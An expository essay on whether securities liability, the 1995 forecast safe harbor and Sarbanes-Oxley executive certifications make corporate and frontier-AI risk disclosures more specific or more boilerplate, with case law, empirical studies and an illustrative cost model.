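# Legal liability and executive certification as remedies for boilerplate disclosure

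## How liability can make disclosure vaguer or more specific

The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 set up the system under which companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must tell investors what could go wrong. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces those acts, has required most companies to include a "Risk Factors" section in their annual report, or Form 10-K. Each risk factor is a paragraph describing one thing that could harm the company. Developers of the most capable AI models have recently taken on similar duties to regulators and the public. Critics complain that much of the text in both kinds of disclosure could apply to any company.

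Two commonly proposed remedies for boilerplate disclosure are legal liability, which punishes companies for false statements, and executive certification, which requires a named executive to sign the document so that a person as well as the firm has something to lose. These remedies may not make disclosure more specific, because a penalty for falsehood applies only to statements that somebody can prove false, and vague statements are hard to prove false.

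### Boilerplate and its measures

Boilerplate is standard wording that would fit almost any company and says little about the one that publishes it. Suppose a developer is writing up the safety tests on a new model. It could print this:

> We test our models for dangerous capabilities before release and apply appropriate safeguards.

Or this:

> On 3 March 2026 Larch-4 solved 26% of the problems in our wet-lab troubleshooting test, below the 40% at which we would postpone release.

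Larch-4 is fictional, but the two sentences differ in specificity, which is how far a text gives names, numbers, dates, thresholds and events that a reader can check. The second sentence gives a model, a test, a threshold and a result, so anyone with access to the test logs could check whether it is true.

Nobody can read thousands of filings that closely, so researchers measure specificity by counting specific details. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used software to count seven kinds of entity (persons, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates) and divided the total by the number of words. The generic sentence above scores zero. The specific one has a date and two percentages in 24 words, or 12.5 per hundred, compared with an average of about five per hundred in the filings they studied. The model's name is not counted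 because products are not among the seven kinds.

Williams Controls, a maker of vehicle components, scored at the high end of the scale. It told investors in 2007 that the Volvo Group accounted for 17% of its sales and Paccar for 14%. The manufacturer Tennant scored at the low end, having warned in 2010 that it sold its products in competitive markets throughout the world. When accounting students rated 94 such texts by hand, their scores had a moderate correlation of 0.51 with the software's. A company could also raise its score by including irrelevant dates.

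Another method measures the use of stock phrases. It comes from *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting* (Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2014), which applied it to over 15,000 companies outside the United States. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) adapts it to risk factors. There, a three-word phrase counts as common if it appears in 10% to 90% of an industry's risk sections. A sentence counts as standardised if it has at least ten common phrases, or if they make up at least a tenth of its three-word phrases. The score is the share of words in standardised sentences. Its correlation with the score for missing names and numbers is only 22%, so a text can avoid phrases common in its industry and still contain no names or numbers to check.

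Language models now allow a third approach, grading the content directly. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a model to grade what UK listed companies wrote about AI in 9,821 annual reports. A "substantive" passage had to describe a specific mechanism and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, and 4.3% did so substantively. Most of the rest were one grade above boilerplate, identifying an area of risk, such as regulation, without giving further detail. The grades are approximate because only one person labelled the passages used to check the model. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) reports a similar rise in volume in US filings, where the share of companies mentioning AI risk went from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the mentions were generic.

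Disclosure was becoming vaguer before AI. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that US annual reports grew longer, more boilerplate and less specific between 1996 and 2013. In *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law*, Badawi and Baker (2026) trained a language model to sort sentences into fact and opinion, counting anything with "may" or "could" as opinion. Between 2007 and 2021, the factual share of the average risk section fell from about 56% to 48%, while its length grew from about 4,500 words to more than 16,000.

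In mutual fund filings from 2011 to 2022, roughly 80% of the language on strategy and principal risks was repeated from the previous year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* argues that this repetition is not a sign of failure, because a fund that has not changed its strategy has little reason to describe it differently. This argument is weaker for a developer that releases a new model every few months.

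### What securities law punishes

Most private suits over annual reports rest on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's rule against fraud in buying and selling securities. The plaintiff must show that a misstatement or omission was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would weigh it in a decision. The plaintiff must also show scienter, meaning intent or recklessness, and a loss that came from relying on the statement. Section 11 of the 1933 Securities Act is harsher because it requires a material error but no proof of scienter. It covers registration statements, which companies file before they offer shares to the public.

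A company that says safety is at the heart of everything it does is engaging in puffery, which is praise or aspiration too vague for a court to treat as a statement of fact that could be false. Opinions are legally riskier. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed section 11 suits over an opinion if the speaker does not hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it leaves out material facts about what the speaker knew or had looked into.

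A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The U.S. Supreme Court's April 2024 decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners, L.P.* depended on the difference between a half-truth and plain silence. A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquid commodities, and the plaintiff said the main one was a heavy fuel oil containing around 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency capped sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5%, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil was declining, its shares fell about 41%.

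Moab, an investor, sued Macquarie, arguing that the company committed fraud by not disclosing a known trend. SEC rules require companies to describe known trends that are likely to affect their income. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that silence alone can't support a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b). The rule forbids leaving out facts needed "in order to make the statements made … not misleading", so it applies only when an omission makes something the company said misleading. The Court compared this kind of half-truth to a child who ate a whole cake telling his parents that he had "dessert", and a pure omission to the child saying nothing. Companies still take some risk by staying silent, because section 11 covers omissions of required facts and the SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules.

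Under the ruling, if Larch-4 had stayed under the threshold on one test and exceeded it on another, a developer with shareholders could omit both results without risking a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b). But publishing only the good result could be a half-truth. Each specific statement therefore adds legal risk, both because it may be wrong and because it may oblige the company to say more.

### What AI developers publish

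A frontier AI framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It sets capability thresholds, commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one, and specifies what happens if it has. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), twelve developers have published one. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice must maintain such a framework, and California requires large developers to publish theirs and to justify any material change within thirty days. Zhu traced 710 commitments across successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. A developer that regrets a precise commitment can therefore rewrite it.

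The transparency report, often called a system card, is released with the model and describes the tests and their results. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes claims that outsiders can check by prompting the model, such as that it refuses a certain kind of request, from claims about training procedures or internal evaluations, which outsiders cannot necessarily reproduce. The Larch-4 sentence makes the second kind of claim, and its author might reasonably expect an error to come to light only through a leak, a regulator or a lawsuit.

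### An illustrative model of the choice

A little arithmetic shows how these pressures combine. The model below is an illustration with made-up numbers, and it assumes a writer who cares only about expected money. Let

- B be the benefit of being specific;
- L the penalty for a false statement;
- ps and pv the chances that the specific and the vague sentence prove false;
- V the penalty for vagueness, and q the chance that someone imposes it.

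The specific sentence is worth B − ps·L to the writer, and the vague one −pv·L − q·V. The writer therefore prefers the specific sentence if

**B + qV > (ps − pv)L**

There is evidence that specific disclosure brings both benefits and legal risk. Hope and colleagues found that share prices moved more on filings with specific risk factors, and that analysts judged those companies' risks more reliably. Badawi and Baker found that when a company raised the factual share of its risk factors by one standard deviation, its shares gained about 0.4 percentage points relative to the market over the next twenty trading days. Its chance of facing a securities class action within two years also rose by about half a percentage point.

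B can also be small or negative. Companies that spend heavily on research write less specific risk factors, which Hope and colleagues attribute to fear of informing competitors. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which specific text about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, but specific text about the consequences did not have the same effect.

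*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* examined 144 lawsuits over forecasts in which a judge ruled on whether the company's risk factors gave adequate warning. Moving from the first to the third quartile of vagueness was associated with a 13.7% lower probability of an adverse ruling. The vaguer warnings may have had other merits that the regressions did not account for. Still, the result runs against the official guidance, which tells companies to be specific.

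Suppose B is $10,000, ps is 5%, pv is 0.2%, and L is $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of California's frontier AI law. The right-hand side is then 4.8% of $1 million, or $48,000. The benefit covers $10,000 of that, so qV must exceed $38,000 before the writer prefers the specific sentence. If nobody punishes vagueness, qV is zero and the generic sentence is better for the writer by $38,000.

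If a legislator who dislikes this result raises the penalty for falsehood to $10 million, the right-hand side becomes $480,000 and qV must exceed $470,000. The higher penalty makes the vague sentence more attractive because it multiplies the difference in risk between the specific sentence and the vague one, and the writer can avoid that added risk by saying less.

Making vague statements easier to sue over should make disclosure more specific, since a higher pv narrows the gap. *Omnicare* provided a rough test because it widened liability for opinions in the two judicial circuits that contain a disproportionate share of public companies. Badawi and Baker found that prospectuses contained more opinion afterwards, the opposite of what the model predicts. However, they only compared prospectuses before and after the decision, and risk factors in annual reports had been drifting towards opinion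 for years.

A writer can also spend money to reduce the chance of error. Suppose that spending $15,000 on checks, such as rerunning the test and having a second team read the logs, cuts ps from 5% to 1%. With L at $1 million, this saves $40,000 in expected penalties, so a writer who has to give the number will pay for the checks. The extra cost of being specific falls by more than half, to $23,000 ($8,000 in expected penalties plus $15,000 for the checks), but it still exceeds the $10,000 benefit. A writer with a free choice therefore publishes the vague sentence, which proves false only once in five hundred times, so liability makes the disclosure more accurate but no more specific.

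| Penalty for falsity (L) | Spending on checks | Extra cost of being specific | qV must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | none | $48,000 | $38,000 |
| $10 million | none | $480,000 | $470,000 |
| $1 million | $15,000 | $23,000 | $13,000 |
| $10 million | $15,000 | $95,000 | $85,000 |

An executive's signature mainly raises L, because the signer faces a personal loss on top of the company's. It may also lower ps if the signer insists on checks before signing. It does not change qV unless the certificate covers vagueness and omission as well as falsity.

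With checking, a smaller penalty for vagueness is enough to produce specific disclosure. If V is $1 million and the chance of incurring it is 2%, the expected penalty, qV, is $20,000. That is too little to stop the writer from being vague without the check, but enough with it to make the writer include the Larch-4 result in the report.

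## The 1995 safe harbor for forecasts and its effect on cautionary language

In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress tried to encourage better warnings by creating a safe harbor, a rule that shields a statement from liability if set conditions are met. A company whose forecast turns out wrong can defeat a shareholder suit if it published "meaningful" warnings with the forecast. Boilerplate warnings are not supposed to qualify, so a company that uses them risks losing its immunity. In the illustrative model, that loss is V, the penalty for vagueness that most disclosure law lacks.

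### From "bespeaks caution" to the statute

Forecasts are awkward for fraud law because an honest one can still turn out false. For decades the SEC avoided the problem by keeping them out of company filings. It relented in 1973, and in 1979 it adopted two rules to protect forecasts made in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Few defendants used the rules, as Horwich explained in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (2010). A judge could not assess good faith without evidence, so the defendant first had to go through discovery, the costly stage in which each side hands over documents and answers questions. In February 1995 California's public pension fund, a large investor, complained to the SEC that the rules protected companies in theory but did not stop the frivolous suits that followed whenever a legitimate forecast failed.

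Judges had meanwhile developed a defence known as "bespeaks caution". It rested on materiality, because a reasonable investor will not give much weight to a forecast accompanied by enough warnings. The best-known case concerned bonds for one of Donald Trump's casinos. In 1993 the Third Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the bondholders' suit because the prospectus was full of warnings about the casino's prospects and its ability to repay the debt. A judge could decide this just by reading the prospectus, so the company could win before discovery began.

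Congress wrote a version of this doctrine into the 1995 Act, which it passed over President Clinton's veto. The committee report that accompanied the Act said the aim was to encourage companies to release forecasts "without fear of open-ended liability". Under the report's guidance, companies had to give substantive information about factors that could realistically cause a forecast to fail, and "boilerplate warnings" would "not suffice". But a company could leave out the factor that later caused the failure and still keep its protection.

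### What the word "or" does

The safe harbor covers forward-looking statements, which include forecasts of revenue or earnings, plans for future operations and the assumptions behind them. If the developer of Larch-4 were a listed company, the safe harbor could protect a prediction that its next model would stay below the 40% threshold, but not the statement that Larch-4 scored 26%, which is about the past. The safe harbor applies only to private suits and excludes some documents, such as those for initial public offerings.

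A company is not liable for a forward-looking statement if any one of these conditions holds:

1. It labelled the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that might make the outcome materially different.
2. The statement was immaterial.
3. The plaintiff fails to prove that the person who made the statement, or the executive who approved it, actually knew it was false or misleading.

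Because "or" joins the conditions, a company needs to satisfy only one of them, and the plaintiff must defeat all three. Actual knowledge is also harder to prove than recklessness, which is enough in an ordinary Rule 10b-5 suit. A material forecast that proves wrong can have the following results.

| | Warnings were meaningful | Warnings were boilerplate or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff cannot prove the speaker knew | Company wins | Company wins |
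| Plaintiff can prove the speaker knew | Disputed | Company loses its protection |

The quality of the warning can therefore change the outcome only when the plaintiff can prove that somebody knew the forecast was false. Suppose judges accept 65% of warnings and careful drafting would raise this to 85%. If warnings were the only defence, better drafting would let 20 more of every 100 companies that shareholders sue win their cases. If plaintiffs can show actual knowledge in only a quarter of suits, and the quality of the warnings is unrelated to which suits those are, better drafting would change the outcome for only five, because the other fifteen would have won with boilerplate.

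Lawyers disagree about whether the safe harbor protects a company that gave good warnings but knew its forecast was false. Horwich argues that it does, because Congress joined the conditions with "or" and modelled the first on the bespeaks caution doctrine, under which courts asked how the warnings affected the reader's view of the forecast. He concludes that a company keeps its protection even if it knowingly omits the risk that made the forecast unlikely to come true, though he concedes that there may be policy reasons for a different law. In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), the Eleventh Circuit similarly held that the speaker's knowledge matters only if the warnings are inadequate.

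Brinker, in *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"* (2012), argues that the safe harbor becomes a licence for fraud if warnings protect forecasts that executives know are false. He accepts that the safe harbor's conditions are alternatives and bases his argument on the word "meaningful". If an executive knows a forecast is false, that knowledge is an important factor that could make results differ, so a warning that conceals it is not meaningful. He adds that honest companies do not need the broader protection, because a plaintiff must already plead facts that support a strong inference of intent before a suit can proceed.

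Horwich's reading fits the text more easily. If knowledge always defeated the first condition, that condition would protect nobody whom the third did not already protect. Brinker's reading avoids this problem, because a company that knows bad news can still qualify by disclosing it. His reading would also do more to encourage specific warnings, because under Horwich's a company can publish a respectable list of risks and omit the one it expects to materialise.

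### What courts accept as meaningful

Ivax, a maker of generic drugs, lost money in the second quarter of 1996 and announced in August that its challenges were behind it. At the end of September it forecast a third-quarter loss of $43 million and listed five factors that could affect the result, including declining prices and the bankruptcy of a customer that owed it $16 million. The actual loss was $179 million. Most of it came from a $104 million write-down of goodwill (the premium a company has paid for other businesses over the value of their identifiable assets), which the list had not mentioned.

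The Eleventh Circuit ruled for Ivax. According to FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements*, the court found the warnings detailed and informative, and held that a company need not name the risk that eventually occurs if it has warned of similar ones. It also treated the whole list as forward-looking, although some items described past events. Ivax's list was fairly specific, with a sum of money and an identifiable event, but the court's rule gives a company little reason to identify its most important risk.

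In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), shareholders sued Baxter, a medical products company, over growth forecasts it had missed. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Seventh Circuit revived it because nobody could tell before discovery whether Baxter had warned of the main risks it faced when it made the forecasts. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, quote the court's criticism that Baxter's "cautionary language remained fixed even as the risks changed". The court's approach gives companies a reason to update their warnings. It also brings back the problem Congress had set out to solve, since plaintiffs can learn what a company saw as its main risks only from its internal documents.

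The Second Circuit considered a similarly static warning in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010). American Express had invested heavily in junk bonds and securities backed by pools of them, and lost $182 million on these investments in the first quarter of 2001. In its quarterly report of 15 May, it said it expected losses for the rest of the year to be substantially lower. Its chief executive had learned earlier that month that more losses were coming, though nobody yet knew how large. In July the company wrote down another $826 million.

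The May report had warned of "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector". Posner of the law firm Cooley explained that the court held this was too vague. American Express knew that rising defaults threatened even the supposedly safer securities in its portfolio, but had not warned of that risk. The judges said the warning verged on boilerplate, and paraphrased it as "if our portfolio deteriorates, then there will be losses in our portfolio". The company had also used the same words in an earlier press release and kept them as the news got worse.

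American Express won anyway because the plaintiffs could not establish a strong inference that its executives knew the forecast was false. The company seemed to be making an honest effort to work out its losses, it had a record of prompt disclosure, and the plaintiffs suggested no motive for deceiving anyone. The safe harbor's third condition therefore protected the company even though its boilerplate failed the first, and using boilerplate cost it only the legal expense of arguing the point.

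The annual report of Harman, a maker of audio equipment, warned that sales could suffer if the company failed to "develop, introduce and achieve market acceptance ...". Almost any manufacturer could give the same warning. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit called such language boilerplate, found Harman's other warnings misleading in light of what had already happened, and reversed the dismissal of the suit. Mintz's *D.C. Circuit Holds "Boilerplate" Forward-Looking Statements Are Not Entitled...* quotes the court as requiring warnings "tailored to the specific future projections" in dispute.

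That standard is hard to reconcile with how companies use their warnings. Nelson and Pritchard note that courts have read "accompanied by" loosely, so a company can make a forecast in a press release or on a call with investors and refer them to the risk factors in its filings. Companies have good reason to write the risk section broadly, because it may have to cover a year's worth of forecasts, including some not yet conceived when it is written.

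### Forecasts after the Act

Congress's first aim was to get companies to publish more forecasts, and there is evidence that it succeeded. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies. After the Act, more of these companies issued forecasts of earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of a lawsuit, which had the most to gain from the new protection. The size and direction of forecast errors did not change significantly.

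The comparison used 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996, the years on either side of the Act, according to Newswise. Companies mostly added long-range forecasts of good news and short-range forecasts of bad news. Some evidence also suggested that the forecasts became more detailed. The illustrative model would predict this, because Congress made precise forecasts less risky to publish when it lowered the expected penalty for an honest error.

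Rosen, a lawyer who reviewed the Act's safe harbor two and a half years after its enactment, thought it had wholly failed to produce more forward-looking disclosure and largely restated existing case law. The SEC had also reported little effect. Johnson and colleagues looked at only three industries, so companies elsewhere may well have carried on as before. They also had no comparison group of companies outside the Act's reach, and fast-growing technology companies might have issued more forecasts in 1996 even without the Act. Still, they counted the forecasts, and it is not obvious why growth alone would have left accuracy unchanged.

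### Risk factors before and after 2005

Until 2005 most companies could choose whether to include risk factors in their annual reports, and some did so to qualify for the safe harbor. The SEC then required nearly all companies except the smallest to include a separate risk factor section, known as Item 1A, and to update it each quarter if the risks changed materially. It told them to write the section in plain English and avoid boilerplate.

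Nelson and Pritchard used this sequence to compare the two policies. They estimated each company's risk of a securities class action between 1996 and 2004. They drew a random sample of 181 companies from those that had been in the riskiest decile in at least one year, and another 112 from those that had never ranked above the sixth decile. They then found the risk factors in each company's annual reports from 1996 to 2010, searching by hand for the years before the SEC required a separate section.

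The median length of high-risk companies' risk factor sections grew steadily from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. The median for low-risk companies stayed below 600 words while disclosure was voluntary. Their sections lengthened sharply in 2005 but generally remained less than half as long as those of the high-risk companies.

The mandate best explains the sudden increase in 2005, since the low-risk companies could have sought the safe harbor's protection for the previous nine years but had shown little interest. The earlier gap between the groups points to the threat of lawsuits. It is less clear how much of that gap Congress caused, because the bespeaks caution doctrine already gave companies a reason to publish warnings before 1996 and the study has no data from that period. The safe harbor probably strengthened an existing incentive, mainly for companies that expected to need it.

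A longer section can still be boilerplate, so Nelson and Pritchard also measured how much companies copied from their own previous reports. They divided the number of three-word phrases that appeared in both years' sections by the number that appeared in either, so identical texts score 1. The median was about 0.61 for companies at high risk of being sued and 0.77 for those at low risk. Risk factors from two different companies typically score 0.01 or 0.02. The high-risk companies revised their warnings more but still reused most of their wording.

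When the mandate took effect, the low-risk companies' score fell sharply as the SEC forced them to write new material for a longer section. The score soon returned to its earlier level as they went back to copying the section.

Changes in litigation risk within a company also affected length more than content. When a company's risk of a lawsuit rose, its risk section grew, but the company did not copy less or write more readably. When the risk fell, the company did not cut anything. Keeping an old warning takes almost no effort and deleting one could prove embarrassing, so companies tend to keep what they add. This may help explain why risk sections have grown so much.

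The mandate made the text more informative at companies that had previously made little effort. While disclosure was voluntary, longer risk sections at high-risk companies were followed by more volatile share prices over the next year, which suggests that the warnings reflected real uncertainty. Low-risk companies showed no such relationship. After 2005, longer sections predicted greater volatility in both groups. These measures don't count names or numbers, so the study offers only indirect evidence about specificity. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that specificity was declining over much the same period.

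### What specific warnings earn

Item 1A gave investors a section to compare across companies. Hope and colleagues linked more specific risk factors in filings from 2006 to 2011 to a stronger share-price reaction, up or down, in the three days around a report's release. To check whether companies with specific risk factors were simply the kind whose shares react strongly to annual reports, they matched each company's 2006 specificity score with its filings from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk factors. The relationship disappeared, which suggests that investors were responding to the text itself.

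Their other test used analysts at Morgan Stanley, who since 2007 have had to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company as well as a central one. If analysts understand a company's risks, a wide gap between the two extremes should precede a large surprise in the share price over the next year. Hope and colleagues compared companies in the top and bottom fifths for specificity and found that the gap reliably predicted the size of the surprise only for those in the top fifth.

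The share-price reaction, however, appeared only among companies with low research spending, so those with the most to hide from competitors also had less to gain from being specific. Still, shareholders sometimes sue companies for not naming a competitor, as in a 2015 class action against the furniture retailer Wayfair for omitting Overstock from the competitors identified in its risk factors.

Judges seem to value specificity less than investors do. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, Cazier, McMullin and Treu classified the reasons judges gave in 409 opinions on whether companies' warnings were adequate, in suits filed between 1996 and 2015. Judges accepted the warnings in 264 of them and rejected them in 145.

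| Reasons for accepting warnings | Times cited | Reasons for rejecting warnings | Times cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the requirement to warn of risks | 94 | Omitted a material risk | 51 |
| Specific or tailored to the company | 57 | Omitted facts, which made them misleading | 46 |
| Included the risk that occurred | 56 | No warnings with the forecast | 35 |
| No clear explanation | 47 | Vague or boilerplate | 35 |
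| Long or numerous | 30 | Described events already under way as risks | 20 |
| Similar to warnings other courts had accepted | 13 | Other | 12 |
| Other | 12 | | |

A lawyer who drafts warnings could conclude from these figures that the safest course is to list more risks and describe them broadly enough to include whatever happens, since judges complained about omissions far more often than about vagueness. One judge praised Motorola's risk factors as "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages". Another accepted a company's warning because it was "virtually identical" to language the Ninth Circuit had approved.

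In the full sample of lawsuits, the odds of dismissal were about one-seventh as high when the court found the warnings inadequate. *Slayton* shows that a company can still win under the third condition despite an inadequate warning, but most companies would prefer not to depend on it.

The same study, which linked vaguer risk factors to fewer adverse rulings, also linked longer ones to fewer adverse rulings, though this result was statistically weaker. Moving from the first to the third quartile of length was associated with a 7.6% lower probability of an adverse ruling. Standard industry phrases made no significant difference once the regressions accounted for length and vagueness. The advantage of vague text came mainly from its lack of names, such as those of people, places and organisations, and less from its lack of numbers. This fits the view that a warning about "a major customer"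 covers more possible problems than a warning about Volvo.

This result may also be skewed because the sample contains only companies that shareholders sued and whose warnings a judge then assessed. If specific warnings discourage some suits, or cause plaintiffs to drop the claims about forecasts, those successes are missing from the data. The specific warnings that remain could be the ones with an obvious gap. Almost all the rulings came before *Harman*, so they are weak evidence of how judges have applied its stricter standard.

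SEC staff can send a company a letter asking it to improve its filing. Across 33,725 annual observations of companies from 2005 to 2015, they were, by contrast, less likely to question risk factors that used phrases common in the company's industry. The effect was small, at about 0.5% between the first and third quartiles. Phrases common across the whole market had no such effect. This may be because reviewers who read dozens of filings from one industry notice the ones that look different.

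### Copying between companies

Some boilerplate spreads because companies copy one another. The published version of *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021) found that when a judge accepted a company's risk factors, others in its industry borrowed the language more often. Companies also lengthened their own risk factors after rulings on their peers. This is an indirect effect of the safe harbor. When a judge decides that one company's warning was good enough for one forecast, competitors can reuse language that a court has already accepted.

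Many companies also meet the requirement to identify forecasts with a stock sentence listing words such as "expect" and "believe" as signs of a forward-looking statement. The court accepted this practice in *Slayton*. In a preliminary paper, *Protecting Forward Looking Statements*, De la Parra, Ramesh and Gaulin (2020) searched 132,303 annual reports for such lists and found that the share with one rose from 13% in 1996 to 91% in 2017. Companies with research spending, losses or other sources of uncertainty were more likely to include a list, which suggests that they wanted the legal protection. Companies also imitated others in their industry, but only in the first seven years. Companies still tailored their lists to some extent, changing the words when their circumstances changed.

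The 2005 mandate gave companies with little fear of lawsuits a reason to copy too, since they now had to fill a section they had never wanted to write. In 2020 the SEC amended its rules to address risk factors that had become long and generic, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (2021) describes. *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023) reports on a review of 440 S&P 500 companies, whose risk factors had stopped growing by their third annual report under the new rules but had not become shorter.

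When the Covid-19 pandemic began the same year, companies had no standard wording for the risk, so researchers could observe how boilerplate developed. Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard examined the pandemic risk factors of 3,000 companies from January 2020 to the end of 2023. The law firm Allen Matkins reported that they found widespread "follow the leader" copying of the earliest disclosures. The pandemic affected an airline and a software company in very different ways, but each could save time and reduce legal risk by starting from a paragraph another company had already published.

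## Chief executives' certifications under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The safe harbor rewards companies for warning investors well. In the summer of 2002, after two enormous accounting frauds had come to light, the SEC and Congress tried threatening executives. Enron, an energy trader in Houston, had used complex partnerships to keep more than $500 million of debt off its books (Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, 2005, *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions*). It filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. In June 2002, the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of operating costs as investments, which made it look far more profitable than it was.

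In 1977, after Lockheed and other companies had used false entries to hide bribes to foreign officials, Congress required companies to keep accurate books and maintain accounting controls. Lacey and colleagues point out that this duty fell on the company, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed a duty on chief executives and finance chiefs personally.

### The sworn statements of August 2002

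In mid-June 2002 the SEC proposed a rule that would make executives certify future reports. According to the law firm Proskauer, WorldCom's announcement persuaded the SEC not to wait. On 27 June it ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 named companies, all with annual revenue above $1.2 billion, either to swear that their latest annual report and the filings that followed it were materially true and complete, or to describe under oath the facts that prevented them from doing so. The SEC published the statements on its website.

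Most of the companies had a deadline of 14 August. In *Taking the Oath*, Griffin and Lont (2003) counted 695 companies with that deadline, of which 631 filed on time. By the end of the next day, only 334 of the filings had fully met the SEC's requirements. The SEC had told officers not to alter the form it supplied. Even forgetting to list one of the reports could put a statement in the category for executives who could not vouch for their accounts.

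The SEC's final list had 16 companies that had failed to vouch adequately for their accounts, according to CNN/Money's *SEC's not-so-sweet 16* (2002). Many, including Enron, WorldCom and the cable company Adelphia, already had notorious accounting problems. A handful of others, such as the lender Household International, restated their results because of the order. So the order brought out some new information, but only at a few companies.

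Under the order's second option, an executive who could not sign had to explain why. This came closer to requiring specificity than anything that replaced it. The permanent certificate has no such alternative, so an executive who cannot truthfully sign it must get the report corrected first or refuse.

### What the officers sign

President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002. Section 302 told the SEC to require a certificate with every quarterly and annual report, and the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) put this into effect on 29 August for companies of every size. The chief executive and the finance chief each sign one. After a revision in 2003, the certificate has five clauses:

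1. The officer has reviewed the report.
2. Based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out no material fact whose absence makes its statements misleading.
3. Based on the officer's knowledge, the financial statements and other financial information fairly present the company's condition, results and cash flows.
4. The certifying officers are responsible for the company's disclosure controls and its internal control over financial reporting. They have designed these controls or supervised their design, evaluated the disclosure controls, reported their conclusions, and disclosed important changes in internal control.
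5. The certifying officers have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in internal control, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in it.

An executive can easily violate the first clause. Posner, in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, describes an SEC complaint alleging that a chief executive signed both a report and its certificate without reading either. The complaint also involved forged auditors' reports, but Posner notes that the SEC could bring the same charge in much milder cases.

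The second clause repeats the half-truth standard that the Supreme Court later interpreted in *Macquarie*, so an executive can certify a report that omits a subject entirely. The clause covers only what the officer knows, so an officer who unknowingly signs a false report has not violated it. The SEC wrote that this knowledge qualifier was not meant to change officers' existing duties. The first and fourth clauses have no such qualifier, which leaves a careless officer more exposed.

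The SEC explained that, under the third clause, a company could follow every accounting rule and still fail to present its finances fairly, for example by leaving out extra detail that investors needed for an accurate picture. An executive could reasonably read this as a duty to be more specific about financial information. A paragraph on the risk of losing a customer or releasing a dangerous product usually falls under the second clause instead.

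Section 906 requires a separate, shorter statement and makes it a crime to certify falsely. The officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the 1934 Act and fairly presents the company's financial condition and results. Title 18 of the U.S. Code punishes officers who certify a report knowing that it doesn't meet either standard, and punishes those who do so wilfully more harshly. Since both offences require knowledge, wilfulness must require something more. Courts in other criminal cases have usually taken this to be awareness that the conduct is unlawful.

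| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the certificate | Accuracy, fair presentation, controls, and reports to auditors | Full compliance with reporting rules, and fair presentation |
| Who can act on a false certificate | SEC, and investors who can prove fraud | Federal prosecutors |
| Required state of mind | Negligence can be enough for the SEC | Knowledge, or knowledge and wilfulness |
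| Maximum criminal penalty | None of its own | $1 million and 10 years if knowing; $5 million and 20 years if wilful |

The heading of section 906 in the Code refers to a failure to certify, but the section's penalties apply only to people who certify falsely. An executive therefore seemed able to avoid prison by signing nothing. Biden (2003), then a senator, put on record in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763* the Justice Department's view that it could use existing criminal laws against executives who failed to file.

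### Disclosure controls and the chain of signatures

The chief executive of a large company cannot personally check a report that runs to hundreds of pages, so Section 302 relies on disclosure controls, the internal procedures that bring information to the people who write and sign the report. The SEC invented the term in its 2002 rule. Companies already had internal controls over their accounts, and the SEC wanted executives to vouch for a wider system that also captured material facts outside the accounts, including developments and risks in the business. It did not require any particular procedure, but it recommended that companies set up a committee to decide what was material.

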